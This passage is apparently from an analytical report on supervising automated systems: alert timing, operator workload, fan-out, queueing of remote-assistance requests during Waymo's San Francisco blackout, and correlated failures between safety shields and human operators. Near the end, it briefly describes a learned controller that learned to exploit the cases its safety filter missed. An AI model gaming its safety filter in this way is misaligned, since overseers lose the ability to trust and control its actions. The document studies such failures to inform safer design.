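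Jiang and colleagues tested it with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order and also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres for over 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the remaining session, the learned policy sent the alerts.

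| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Area explored per alert (m²) | – | 49.8 | 73.1 |
| NASA-TLX score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy led to significantly more exploration and a significantly lower workload than either alternative. Multiplying the averages suggests that it cut useless alerts from about nine to four per session, but useful ones only from about eight to seven.

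Progress per alert overstates the learned policy's benefit because it divides everything the robot explored by the number of alerts. Dividing the averages in the table gives 35 square metres per alert for the fixed rule and 63 for the learned policy. The reported figures are higher, presumably because the researchers calculated a ratio for each person first. If the learned policy had explored no more ground than the fixed rule, its ratio would still have been 56, so about three quarters of the improvement comes from sending fewer alerts. The 14 percent increase in explored area is more convincing evidence for the policy.

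Workload was highest when there were no alerts. Participants said the alerts let them check pictures without constantly watching the robot. Fewer requests therefore do not always mean less work, because people who can't rely on being alerted have to keep watching the robot.

The experiment can't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because participants compared the learned policy only with a crude fixed rule. In simulation, the researchers also tried a simpler method that asked for help when the network predicted that the robot was likely to get stuck and that help was likely to work. Its gain in explored area over the fixed rule was a little over half the learned policy's. Engineers could inspect and adjust this method much more easily than the learned policy, so it would have been worth testing with people.

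### Correcting drones instead of flying them

The operator's workload also depends on what the controller can do by itself. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) built a simulator in which five drones defend an airport against an intruder. For 30 to 40 episodes, eleven people directed all five drones by setting waypoints. For another 30 to 40, they supervised drones already trained with reinforcement learning and corrected them when necessary.

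Correcting the trained drones was significantly less demanding on every NASA-TLX scale except physical demand, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The corrections were also good training data. Drones that learned from 500 corrected episodes won more than 80 percent of their games after 1,000 training episodes, while drones without such examples needed at least 3,500 to reach about 80 percent.

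However, everyone did the easier job last, so some of the drop in workload may have come from practice. Of the 30 people who agreed to take part, 19 did not finish, and they may have found the work more tiring than those who did. Participants decided when to step in and the drones never sent requests for help, so the lower workload came from better drones and a smaller task rather than well-timed requests. Islam and colleagues did not test whether people with less to do were slower to notice a drone's mistake.

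### A proposal for nuclear control rooms

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that predicts an operator's workload instead of measuring it. A language model turns the steps of a written procedure into a simulation of the operator finding each button, remembering each reading and clicking. Another module estimates the probability of a mistake. A "safety gate" then combines these estimates and sets how much the software may do.

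The simulation also estimates the chance that the operator runs out of time. Following guidance from the US nuclear regulator, Xiao and colleagues assume that the time people need follows a log-normal curve with σ = 0.28. Applied to the grid example, where the operator needs 13 minutes and the line disconnects after 15, the chance of being too late is

1 − Φ( ln(15 / 13) / 0.28 ) = 1 − Φ(0.51) ≈ 30 percent

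Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 13 minutes is the median. So an operator who meets the timing condition on average may still fail it almost a third of the time. A designer can do this useful calculation without a language model.

The safety gate is harder to defend. When the predicted workload or risk is high, the software can only make suggestions. It explains each one, and the operator has to approve it. This keeps the operator in charge but gives an overloaded person more to read and confirm. The risk module also takes up to 150 seconds to assess a complex situation, by which time the operator's workload may have changed.

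Xiao and colleagues tested the system in a reactor simulator with three graduate students of nuclear science rather than licensed operators. Each student spent 20 to 40 minutes on a shutdown procedure. The paper later refers to six participants, and it reports about three hours of data, more than three students could have produced in sessions of that length. The researchers say the predicted workload matched the students' NASA-TLX ratings, but they don't report those ratings. They also didn't compare people with and without the system, so the trial doesn't show that the system prevents errors.

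### When the operator has too little to do

Reducing workload improves safety only up to a point. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) warns that automating at every opportunity may harm people's ability to respond. If a learned controller asks for help once a month, its operator may have plenty of free attention but have stopped using it to watch the grid.

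Di Flumeri and colleagues looked for this effect in 14 professional air traffic controllers from Italy. In a simulation of traffic at Munich airport, automation did nearly everything for 45 minutes, and the controllers had to step in only if aircraft came dangerously close to each other. In another 45-minute session, software estimated the controllers' vigilance from brain signals and could change the level of automation every five minutes. If vigilance had mostly been low, the software returned tasks such as resolving conflicts to the controllers, gave them questions about the traffic and highlighted aircraft they had not looked at for a while.

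| | Constant automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in vigilance from first to last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Share of time with low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| NASA-TLX score | 38 | 43 |

The controllers also noticed new aircraft sooner with adaptive automation. Even with it, they spent over 17 of the 45 minutes with low vigilance. Their workload was slightly but not significantly higher, as a designer would expect after giving bored people more to do.

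The vigilance index may partly have measured activity rather than vigilance. To calibrate it, the researchers treated the first five minutes of a quiet session as high vigilance and the last five as low. They asked the controllers two questions during those first minutes, so the software may have learned to recognise someone who is answering questions or has just sat down. Handing back tasks could then raise the index without making people better at noticing a failure. Di Flumeri and colleagues had no direct measure of performance, because the controllers had almost nothing to do in the fully automated session. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* also analyses such signals, but its 14 controllers match this group in employer, age and laboratory, so it is probably not an independent replication.

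The researchers acknowledge that they should also have handed back tasks at random times. If that worked equally well, the brain signals would be unnecessary. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy made a similar comparison in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Their participants flew a simulated aircraft while automation looked after the engine gauges, and most missed many of the automation's failures. One group then took over the gauges for ten minutes at a fixed time. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly took over. Afterwards, both groups caught significantly more failures than people whose automation had stayed on. A short spell of manual work therefore improved monitoring even when its timing didn't depend on the operator's performance.

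### How many alarms are too many

Process plants have long controlled workload with a cruder tool, which is to limit the average number of alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association gives these rules of thumb for normal operation in its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191:

| Average rate per operator | Judgement |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
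| One every two minutes | Probably too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

IEC 62682, the international standard for alarm management in the process industries, uses similar figures. It treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage, and it describes more than ten in ten minutes as an alarm flood.

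The learned policy in the robot experiment sent 10.7 alerts in ten minutes, which would count as an alarm flood in a process plant. Participants coped because most alerts needed only a glance and a click. The number of alarms is therefore a poor measure of workload unless the designer also knows how long each one takes to handle. Averages also hide the worst moments, since 144 alarms in a day average six an hour, the target rate, even if they all arrive within a single hour. A learned controller's requests add to the plant's existing alarms, so an operator who already gets twelve an hour has no capacity for them.

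### A rule for spacing requests

Suppose each request from the grid controller takes the operator 2 minutes. Twelve requests an hour then fill 24 minutes, or 40 percent of the operator's time, and 24 requests fill 80 percent. Waiting time grows faster than the workload. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is about 40 seconds at the lower rate and 4 minutes at the higher rate.

A designer could manage this with task counts alone. Every ten minutes, the software works out what share of that time the operator spent on requests, and then applies these rules, whose figures are only examples:

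- *Overload.* If the load is above 70 percent, start holding back requests that are not urgent.
- *Recovery.* Stop holding them once the load falls below 50 percent, and release the backlog at no more than one request every five minutes.
- *Urgent requests.* Never delay them. A request is urgent if the operator must start on it within 15 minutes, so a request on hold can become urgent.
- *Underload.* If the load stays below 10 percent for half an hour, offer a practice task, and end it as soon as a real request arrives.

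The following hour shows how this works:

| Ten minutes from | New requests (urgent) | Sent to the operator | Load | What the software does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 2 (0) | 2 | 40% | Sends everything |
| 14:10 | 4 (1) | 4 | 80% | Holds non-urgent requests |
| 14:20 | 4 (3) | 3 | 60% | Keeps holding them |
| 14:30 | 3 (1) | 1 | 20% | Starts to release the three on hold |
| 14:40 | 1 (0) | 3 | 60% | Releases the last one |
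| 14:50 | 0 (0) | 1 | 20% | Sends everything |

The gap between 70 and 50 percent keeps the software from constantly switching between holding and releasing requests. With a single threshold at 70, the software would have released the request on hold at 14:30. The operator would then have had four requests in the next ten minutes, which would have raised the load to 80 percent and made the software start holding requests again. Releasing all three requests at 14:40 would have had the same effect.

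The operator still handles all 14 requests, so the rule only spreads the work out. It would have hardly helped if most of the requests had been urgent. A control room where most requests are urgent needs a second operator, a better controller or an automatic safety layer that can handle some problems itself.

The rule also relies on the controller to classify requests as urgent, which it is likely to do worst in unfamiliar situations. Requests of uncertain urgency should therefore go straight to the operator. The operator should also be able to open the list of held requests at any time, because someone who has just finished a difficult task may be free before the ten-minute average shows it. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) treats who decides when automation steps in as a separate design choice. For held requests, it seems sensible to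 let the software propose the delay and the operator overrule it.

Practice tasks need similar care. An operator could diagnose a recorded overload on a separate, clearly marked screen, or take over routine switching for ten minutes while a shield checks each action. Real switching keeps the operator aware of the grid's current state, but it exposes the grid to mistakes by someone who may be out of practice. Recorded overloads are safer and can include rare failures.

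The experiments support using such tasks to counter fading attention within a session. They do not show whether the tasks preserve skill, because none followed people for longer than a few sessions. To find out, a grid company would have to give some operators regular practice for a year or more, then test them and their colleagues with an unexpected failure.

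## How many systems can one operator supervise?

An employer can also keep an underused operator busy by adding more systems to supervise, which saves money. But participants in the ThriftyDAgger study found even three robots hard to watch at once. How many systems one person can supervise depends on how often each one needs attention and for how long.

### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns away from it. *Interaction effort* is, roughly, the time the person needs to get it going again. Then

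fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

Suppose a delivery robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. The fan-out is 22 / 2 = 11 robots. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is 1.

A designer can increase the number of robots one operator can supervise without making the robots more useful. A slower robot takes longer to get into trouble, so its neglect time is longer, but it gets less done. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that very detailed instructions might let a robot work alone for longer, but the operator could spend more time writing them than the robot saves.

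The formula also assumes that the operator never rests. Someone supervising 11 of these robots would be busy 100 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance deteriorated significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Staying within that limit means supervising at most seven delivery robots.

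Neglect time is hard to measure in advance. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tried placing a simulated robot at a random point with a random goal and timing how long it made progress. This consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone, because they redirected it early when they saw a dead end coming, or distrusted it and gave it only short tasks. A designer who relies on the robot's technical ability alone will therefore overestimate how many robots one operator can handle.

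Olsen and Wood also divide the interaction into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. Checking and choosing take longer with every robot added, and recalling takes longer when the robots are in very different situations. Interaction time therefore tends to rise with the number of robots, although the formula treats it as fixed.

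### Adding the time that robots wait

A robot in trouble may also have to wait, either because the operator is helping another one or because the operator hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each delivery robot waits 3 minutes before anyone notices its problem and 1 more minute while the operator helps another robot, the fan-out falls from 11 to 20 / (2 + 3 + 1) + 1, or about 4.

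They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Everyone did one half-hour session with 7 such events and one with 13. The participants used one of four versions of the planning software, with three people on each:

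- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
- the timeline with warnings about busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Problems the operator hadn't noticed caused the longest waits, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when a drone waited for the operator to finish with another. Including waiting time in the calculation lowered the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one operator can control) by 36 to 67 percent in the busier sessions, depending on the software.

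Even the version that armed and fired by itself lost 36 percent. The version with suggestions did badly because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. A display meant to reduce workload can therefore draw attention away from the systems it describes. But only three people used each version, so one unusual participant could have changed the result.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Cummings and Mitchell inferred from mouse clicks whether an operator had noticed a problem, so someone thinking about it without touching the mouse would count as unaware. They also measured all the waits with four drones. Queues would probably be longer with eight, so one cannot simply apply the formula to a larger group. They present their result as an upper limit rather than a forecast.

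### A queue with a pool of operators

Giving each operator their own group of vehicles is inefficient in a large fleet, because one operator may be overloaded while another has nothing to do. A shared pool of operators avoids this because each request goes to whoever is free, but that person knows nothing about the vehicle beforehand.

The following request rates are invented. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, which makes 50 requests a minute. If 70 agents need one minute per request, they can answer 70 a minute and are busy 71 percent of the time. Call centres use the *Erlang C* formula to work out how often a caller has to wait:

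P(wait) = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + W), where W = (Aᴺ / N!) × N / (N − A)

N is the number of agents and A is the average number of requests that would be in progress if nobody ever had to wait, here 50. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another. For 70 agents it gives:

| Requests per minute | Time agents are busy | Requests that have to wait |
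|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 86% | 15% |
| 65 | 93% | 44% |
| 100 | 100% | Practically all, in a growing queue |

At the normal rate, the centre appears to have plenty of staff. If the rate doubles to 100 a minute, the backlog grows by 30 a minute. It would eventually stop growing, because a vehicle waiting for an answer usually sends no new requests. Once about 900 vehicles were waiting, the other 2,100 would send 70 requests a minute, as many as the agents can answer. But nearly a third of the fleet would then be standing still or proceeding without help, and each new request would wait about 12 minutes.

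A sudden burst is just as bad. If one event makes 700 vehicles send requests in the same minute, the agents need ten minutes to answer them, even if no other request arrives. Those 700 would add less than 1 percent to the day's total of 72,000, so they would hardly show up in daily averages.

Goodall (2024) described this problem in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* before it occurred on a large scale. He estimated that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support every car in the United States if all of them drove themselves and each needed five minutes of an operator's help once every 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at an average moment. If an emergency there made them all need a remote driver at once, the entire national workforce could help only about one in eight, and most of those operators would be off duty.

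A single vehicle can also produce a burst. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, discuss a scheme in which a vehicle that predicts difficulty sends its situation to a support centre. Software there simulates several possible outcomes of the next few moments, and a different person chooses a path for each. The vehicle receives the answers before it needs them, which could help with the timing condition, but every request occupies many people at once. Daw and colleagues still conclude that remote support would need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car.

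### What robotaxi companies do

Robotaxi companies already run such centres. Their vehicles rely on learned software, but the companies use reinforcement learning for at most part of its development, so the vehicles are not examples of the learned controllers discussed so far. The queueing problem is the same, because it depends on how often systems need help and how long people take to respond, not on how the systems were trained. The request rates do not carry over, however, and a power grid cannot stop as a car usually can.

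According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The agents answer questions that a vehicle sends, and its software can use or reject the advice. They do not watch the vehicles, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "overseeing" the robotaxis.

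In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use such staff. Most replied that their staff can only advise. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, wrote that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. At Zoox, supervisors track how busy the staff are and make fewer robotaxis available when necessary. This prevents some future requests but does not help a vehicle that is already waiting.

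Tesla goes further and lets its operators drive a car remotely as a last resort, to move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it. According to Tesla's letter, they can take control only when the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and cannot exceed 10 mph. The fan-out falls back to 1 while an operator is driving, so a company could not rescue hundreds of cars at once this way. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used it outside training.

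According to Waymo's letter, the vehicles settle most of their questions themselves before an agent answers, so the number of requests overstates the agents' work. But each request can go only to an agent certified for that type, so if hundreds of vehicles send the same type of question, far fewer than 70 agents may be able to answer.

### What the companies keep to themselves

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles request help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called the figure a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen and that it tracks them by city and time of day to plan staffing. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for 6 percent. These shares do not show whether the total number of interactions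 rose or fell.

Waymo's public figures do give a rough upper limit on the time agents spend on each ride. Its 400,000 rides a week average about 40 a minute, so 70 agents have at most 1.8 minutes per ride. Agents could not be guiding the cars for most of a journey, but they could be answering a short question on every ride, which would leave the centre little spare capacity in an emergency.

Counts of disengagements, when automated driving stops and a person takes over, are a poor substitute for the missing figures. An anonymous former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he intervened about 30 times a day, according to the letter the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent to the companies. Waymo had reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020, though the two figures may count different events. Goodall's estimate of 19,072 operators uses a disengagement rate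 from 2018, so it could be much too low if vehicles also ask for advice in situations that don't count as disengagements.

The senator's investigation also compared average one-way transmission delays, which ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. These delays matter for remote driving because a car at 10 m/s travels 3 metres in 300 milliseconds. They matter less for advice, at least while the vehicle checks the advice against its own sensor data, and waiting in a queue for an operator can add a much longer delay than the network does.

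All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and then illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Hurrying agents through a backlog could make such mistakes more common.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They can do this without help, but in some cases they first requested confirmation from a human agent that it was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

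This time many vehicles sent requests at once. The agents fell behind, and some vehicles waited so long that they added to the congestion. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That is about half the fleet Waymo reported for six cities two months later, so the figure may include some vehicles more than once.

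People had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases, and police, firefighters or other first responders moved at least two of them. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation that had caused the blackout.

Waymo says its vehicles successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every crossing had taken an agent one minute, 70 agents could have handled them all in about 100 minutes. Waymo has not published how many agents were on duty in December, how many could answer this type of question or how long each answer took. But the calculation suggests that it did more harm for so many requests to arrive at once than for there to be so many in total.

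The backlog may also have worsened because some robotaxis were blocking others, as legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures from that day. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* points out that freeing them may require helping particular vehicles first, which is difficult for a centre that handles each request separately. If an agent correctly answered a request from the car at the back of a line, that car still couldn't move. Smith also suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many, though he calls this speculation. Fleet-DAgger, the robot-training method that assigns supervisors by priority, addresses part of this problem, but the priorities would have to account for which vehicles are blocking others.

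Smith also asks what a robotaxi does while it waits for an answer. A late answer does little harm if the vehicle keeps moving safely or gets out of the way. If it stops in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably should not count as a vehicle that can manage without a human driver. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey two months later that its software stays in control during a request and keeps making its own decisions, but some of its vehicles had still stopped in the road in December.

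### Waymo's changes and the hearing

As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service, told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. It then began updating the software to give vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

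The software update deals with the immediate cause, because a vehicle that already has information about the power cut has less need to request confirmation. It also removes some human checks in an unusual situation, which is reasonable if the vehicles handle dark signals well. Waymo's 7,000 crossings are some evidence of this, although the company does not say how many of them an agent had confirmed. The update would help less in an earthquake, when debris, damaged roads and failing mobile networks might cause vehicles to request help for different reasons.

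At a hearing held by a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, according to SFCTA's summary. In one case, the company took almost an hour to respond to the city. First responders could have used those calls to tell Waymo which vehicles were blocking an ambulance, so the calls were among the most urgent messages it received on the day of the surge. Waymo said it had since given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most important problems first.

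City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its vehicles. But Waymo's representatives declined to say how long stalled vehicles had blocked traffic, what the ratio of remote staff to vehicles was, or when the company would have enough capacity to respond faster. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had published worldwide totals of 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles, which do not show how many people could have helped San Francisco.

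Regulators have not settled how many systems one operator can supervise. Senator Edward J. Markey's report, published at the end of March, found no federal standards for remote assistance. His office announced that he was calling on the federal road safety agency to investigate and was working on legislation. San Francisco officials expect Waymo to follow AB 1777, a California law on how driverless vehicles and first responders interact at emergency scenes.

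### Planning for many requests at once

Fan-out and Erlang C both assume that systems run into trouble independently. A blackout, a storm or a faulty software update can affect hundreds of them in the same minute, and the average number of systems per operator is then a poor predictor of how long each one will wait for help.

Hiring more operators is expensive. If 1,000 vehicles in a city request help at the same moment and each answer takes a minute, the company needs 500 operators ready to answer them all within two minutes. Most of those operators would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Answering the most urgent requests first is cheaper, but the other vehicles still have to wait.

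Every system therefore needs a safe action that it can take without an operator's answer. The action has to start early enough to work, so a car should decide whether to cross a dark junction before it enters, rather than stop in the middle to ask. It also has to work without a network connection, since the event that causes the requests may also cut the connection. Finally, it has to remain safe when hundreds of systems take it at once. If hundreds of cars pull over, for example, they may fill the kerbs and leave the last ones in the traffic lane. A company could test this by simulating a whole fleet with no operators and counting how many vehicles end up in the way.

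In the grid example, an operator needs 8 minutes to deal with an overload after an alert. If each controller needed this help once a day, the estimated fan-out would be 1,440 / 8, or 180 controllers per operator. But if a storm overloaded lines under two controllers at the same time, the operator would finish with the second line after 16 minutes, but that line would disconnect after 15. The second controller would have to make a quick correction by itself, such as the two-minute cut in wind output from the sample alert, and the operator could look for a cheaper remedy afterwards.

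## Do the human and automatic layers fail independently?

A grid controller that cuts wind output by itself may have a shield that checks its actions and an operator who reviews them. Engineers combine layers of protection like these because none is perfect and one may catch what another misses. A layer adds less safety if it tends to fail on the same occasions as the others.

### When to multiply the probabilities

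Suppose a shield misses 1 percent of the hazardous actions that a controller proposes, and tests show that the operator misses 10 percent of hazardous actions. If the two fail independently, 1% × 10% = 0.1% of hazardous actions get past both. *Independently* means that a miss by the shield makes a miss by the operator no more likely. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(shield misses) × P(operator misses, given that the shield has missed)

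This rule always holds. A designer who uses the operator's ordinary miss rate for the last term is assuming independence, perhaps without noticing.

A *common-cause failure* is one fault or condition that disables several layers at once. Suppose a fifth of the shield's misses come from faulty measurements that also appear on the operator's screen. The operator cannot catch these, which make up 0.2 percent of all hazardous actions, and misses a tenth of the remaining 0.8 percent. The total is 0.28 percent. If the operator has also relaxed because the shield is nearly always right, and now misses half of that 0.8 percent, the total is 0.6 percent. As a formula,

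P(both miss) = s × [β + (1 − β) × m]

where s is the shield's miss rate, β is the share of its misses that also blind the operator, and m is the operator's miss rate for the rest.

| Assumption | Hazardous actions that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Shield alone | 100 |
| Shield and an independent operator | 10 |
| A fifth of the shield's misses also blind the operator | 28 |
| The operator also misses half of the rest | 60 |

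In theory the operator makes the system ten times safer, but in the last row the improvement is less than twofold. Restoring the operator's attention would reduce the number of dangerous actions let through from 60 to 28, while separate measurements alone would reduce it only to 50. Once the operator is attentive, separate measurements matter more, because even a perfect operator would let through the 20 actions that neither layer can recognise as dangerous.

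Two layers can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because some hazards are hard for both. Suppose nine hazards in ten are obvious, and the shield misses 0.1 percent of these and the operator 5 percent. Of the subtle ones, the shield misses 9.1 percent and the operator 55 percent. The overall miss rates are still 1 and 10 percent, and within each group the layers fail independently. But about 0.5 percent of all hazards get past both layers, five times the 0.1 percent found by multiplying the overall rates, because nearly all the hazards the shield misses are subtle ones, which the operator often misses too.

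### How the layers become linked

The human and automatic layers can fail together when they rely on the same measurements. If a sensor reads zero on an overloaded line, the controller may send more power through the line, the shield will allow it, and the operator's screen will show nothing wrong.

Layers can also share a model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys software that learns to predict what an action will lead to. Some systems use one network both to propose actions and to judge them, and the survey warns that the shared data and internal representations then create common-mode (or common-cause) failure. In its example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view and predicts a clear path. A safety check that uses the same memory would miss the obstacle too.

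Planning makes a shared model more dangerous. Wang and colleagues note that a planner tends to favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Even if the model is right about 99 actions out of 100, the planner may pick the hundredth because the model's error makes it look best. A shield that relies on the same model would approve the action for the same reason. The shield's miss rate on randomly chosen hazards can therefore be much lower than its miss rate on the actions a controller actually proposes. Removing the model from the finished system does not necessarily help, because a policy trained on the model's predictions can keep its biases.

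A controller can also learn to exploit the cases a filter misses, as the Road Runner controller did in the Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues. Testing the filter before the controller had learned to do this would have given a misleadingly low miss rate.

Even a shield without blind spots affects what the controller learns. If the shield replaces a dangerous action and the controller receives the reward for the replacement, training never exposes the controller to the harm and doesn't discourage it from proposing the action again. The controller may look safe in every test with the shield on and be dangerous as soon as the shield fails. It also proposes more dangerous actions for the shield to catch. In Malik's grid experiment, the shield blocked 23.6 actions per episode from one controller and 0.25 from another. If a shield missed 1 percent of the hazardous actions from each, the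 first controller would get one past it about every four episodes and the second about every 400.

The operator's display may depend on the component that has failed. In the Tempe crash, the alert came too late because it relied on the same software that had failed to predict the pedestrian's path. Likewise, a grid controller that wrongly classifies line 12 as safe will not alert the operator about it, so an operator who waits for an alert provides no protection.

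One event can increase the demands on every layer. The San Francisco power cut, for example, led many robotaxis to request confirmation at once. An estimate of the human agents' reliability based on ordinary days would not have applied that day.

### Why people check less behind a reliable machine

All these links would exist even if operators' alertness did not depend on what the machine did, but much of the evidence suggests that it does. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency, or insufficient checking of automation, occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. In one of the best-known experiments, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people flying a simulated aircraft caught far fewer failures of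 its automatic engine monitoring when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low.

A person who checks less in these conditions is not necessarily lazy. If the machine is right 999 times in 1,000 and the manual tasks need constant correction, spending more time on the manual tasks is sensible most of the time. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that "complacency" often seems to explain errors that actually result from complex reasoning under uncertainty. The right remedy depends on the cause. A warning to pay attention might help someone who has stopped trying, but not someone who checks the evidence and lets the computer's answer influence how they read it.

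### Two people watching the same machine

An employer who distrusts one operator may add another. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), tested this arrangement with 36 people in a simulated chemical control room. For 48 minutes, participants ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed one reaction chamber after another, always correctly. They could check each diagnosis by opening two raw measurements. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner behind a screen was monitoring the same system and that only the pair's joint result would count.

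| | Diagnoses fully checked, of 144 |
|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112 |
| Each person working with a partner | 85 |
| Both partners combined | 125 |

People with a partner checked significantly less than people working alone, and their checking declined slightly during the session while the others' increased. Psychologists call reduced effort in a group *social loafing*. If both partners had worked as hard as people alone and skipped diagnoses independently, they would together have checked about 137. At their reduced effort, they would have checked 119 if they had skipped independently. They checked 125, so the partners did not tend to skip the same diagnoses, and the shortfall from 137 came from each of them checking less.

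The experiment shows that a pair is much less reliable than multiplication suggests. Cymek and colleagues go further and conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a partner, because the difference between 125 and 112 was not significant. That conclusion is too strong, because the number of unchecked diagnoses fell from 32 to 19, and an experiment of this size could easily fail to confirm a real improvement.

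Earlier studies point the same way. According to Cymek and colleagues, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two people made no fewer errors than one when monitoring with an automated aid, but did not record how much each person checked. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) did, and found that people with a partner checked less. But people working alone checked almost everything, which left little room for pairs to do better.

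The automation did fail in two later experiments by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People who shared the monitoring found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But when participants expected feedback afterwards on their own performance, those who shared the task monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs found more failures than one person did. This suggests that loafing depends on how an employer organises the work, at least over the length of an experiment.

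### Checking after a robot

People may also make less effort when they work beside a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students looked for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and the students moved a small window across them with the mouse to see each part clearly. One group worked alone. The other checked boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects, looking for any it had missed. The researchers staged the robot's inspection so that it marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session and missed five near the end.

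People working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3, so the human miss rate rose from 15 to 34 percent. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, however, so the finding needs replication. An earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), in which people filled gift bags alone or with a partner, found no difference in output when the partner was a robot.

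The two groups in the circuit-board experiment spent equally long on each picture, uncovered about 90 percent of it, and gave similarly high ratings to their own effort and performance. The researchers suspect that people working after the robot looked at the defects without taking them in. If so, neither asking operators nor using a camera to check that they are looking at the screen would reveal the problem.

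Despite this, the robot helped a great deal. It missed 5 of 96 defects, and people then missed 34 percent of those, so about 1.8 percent got past both. People working alone missed about 20 percent of all defects. Someone who assumed independence would have predicted 0.8 percent, which is too low by a factor of about two, but would have been right that the second layer was valuable. Real inspection might be worse, because the defects the researchers chose for the robot to miss were no harder to see than the others, while a real robot would probably miss the faint ones.

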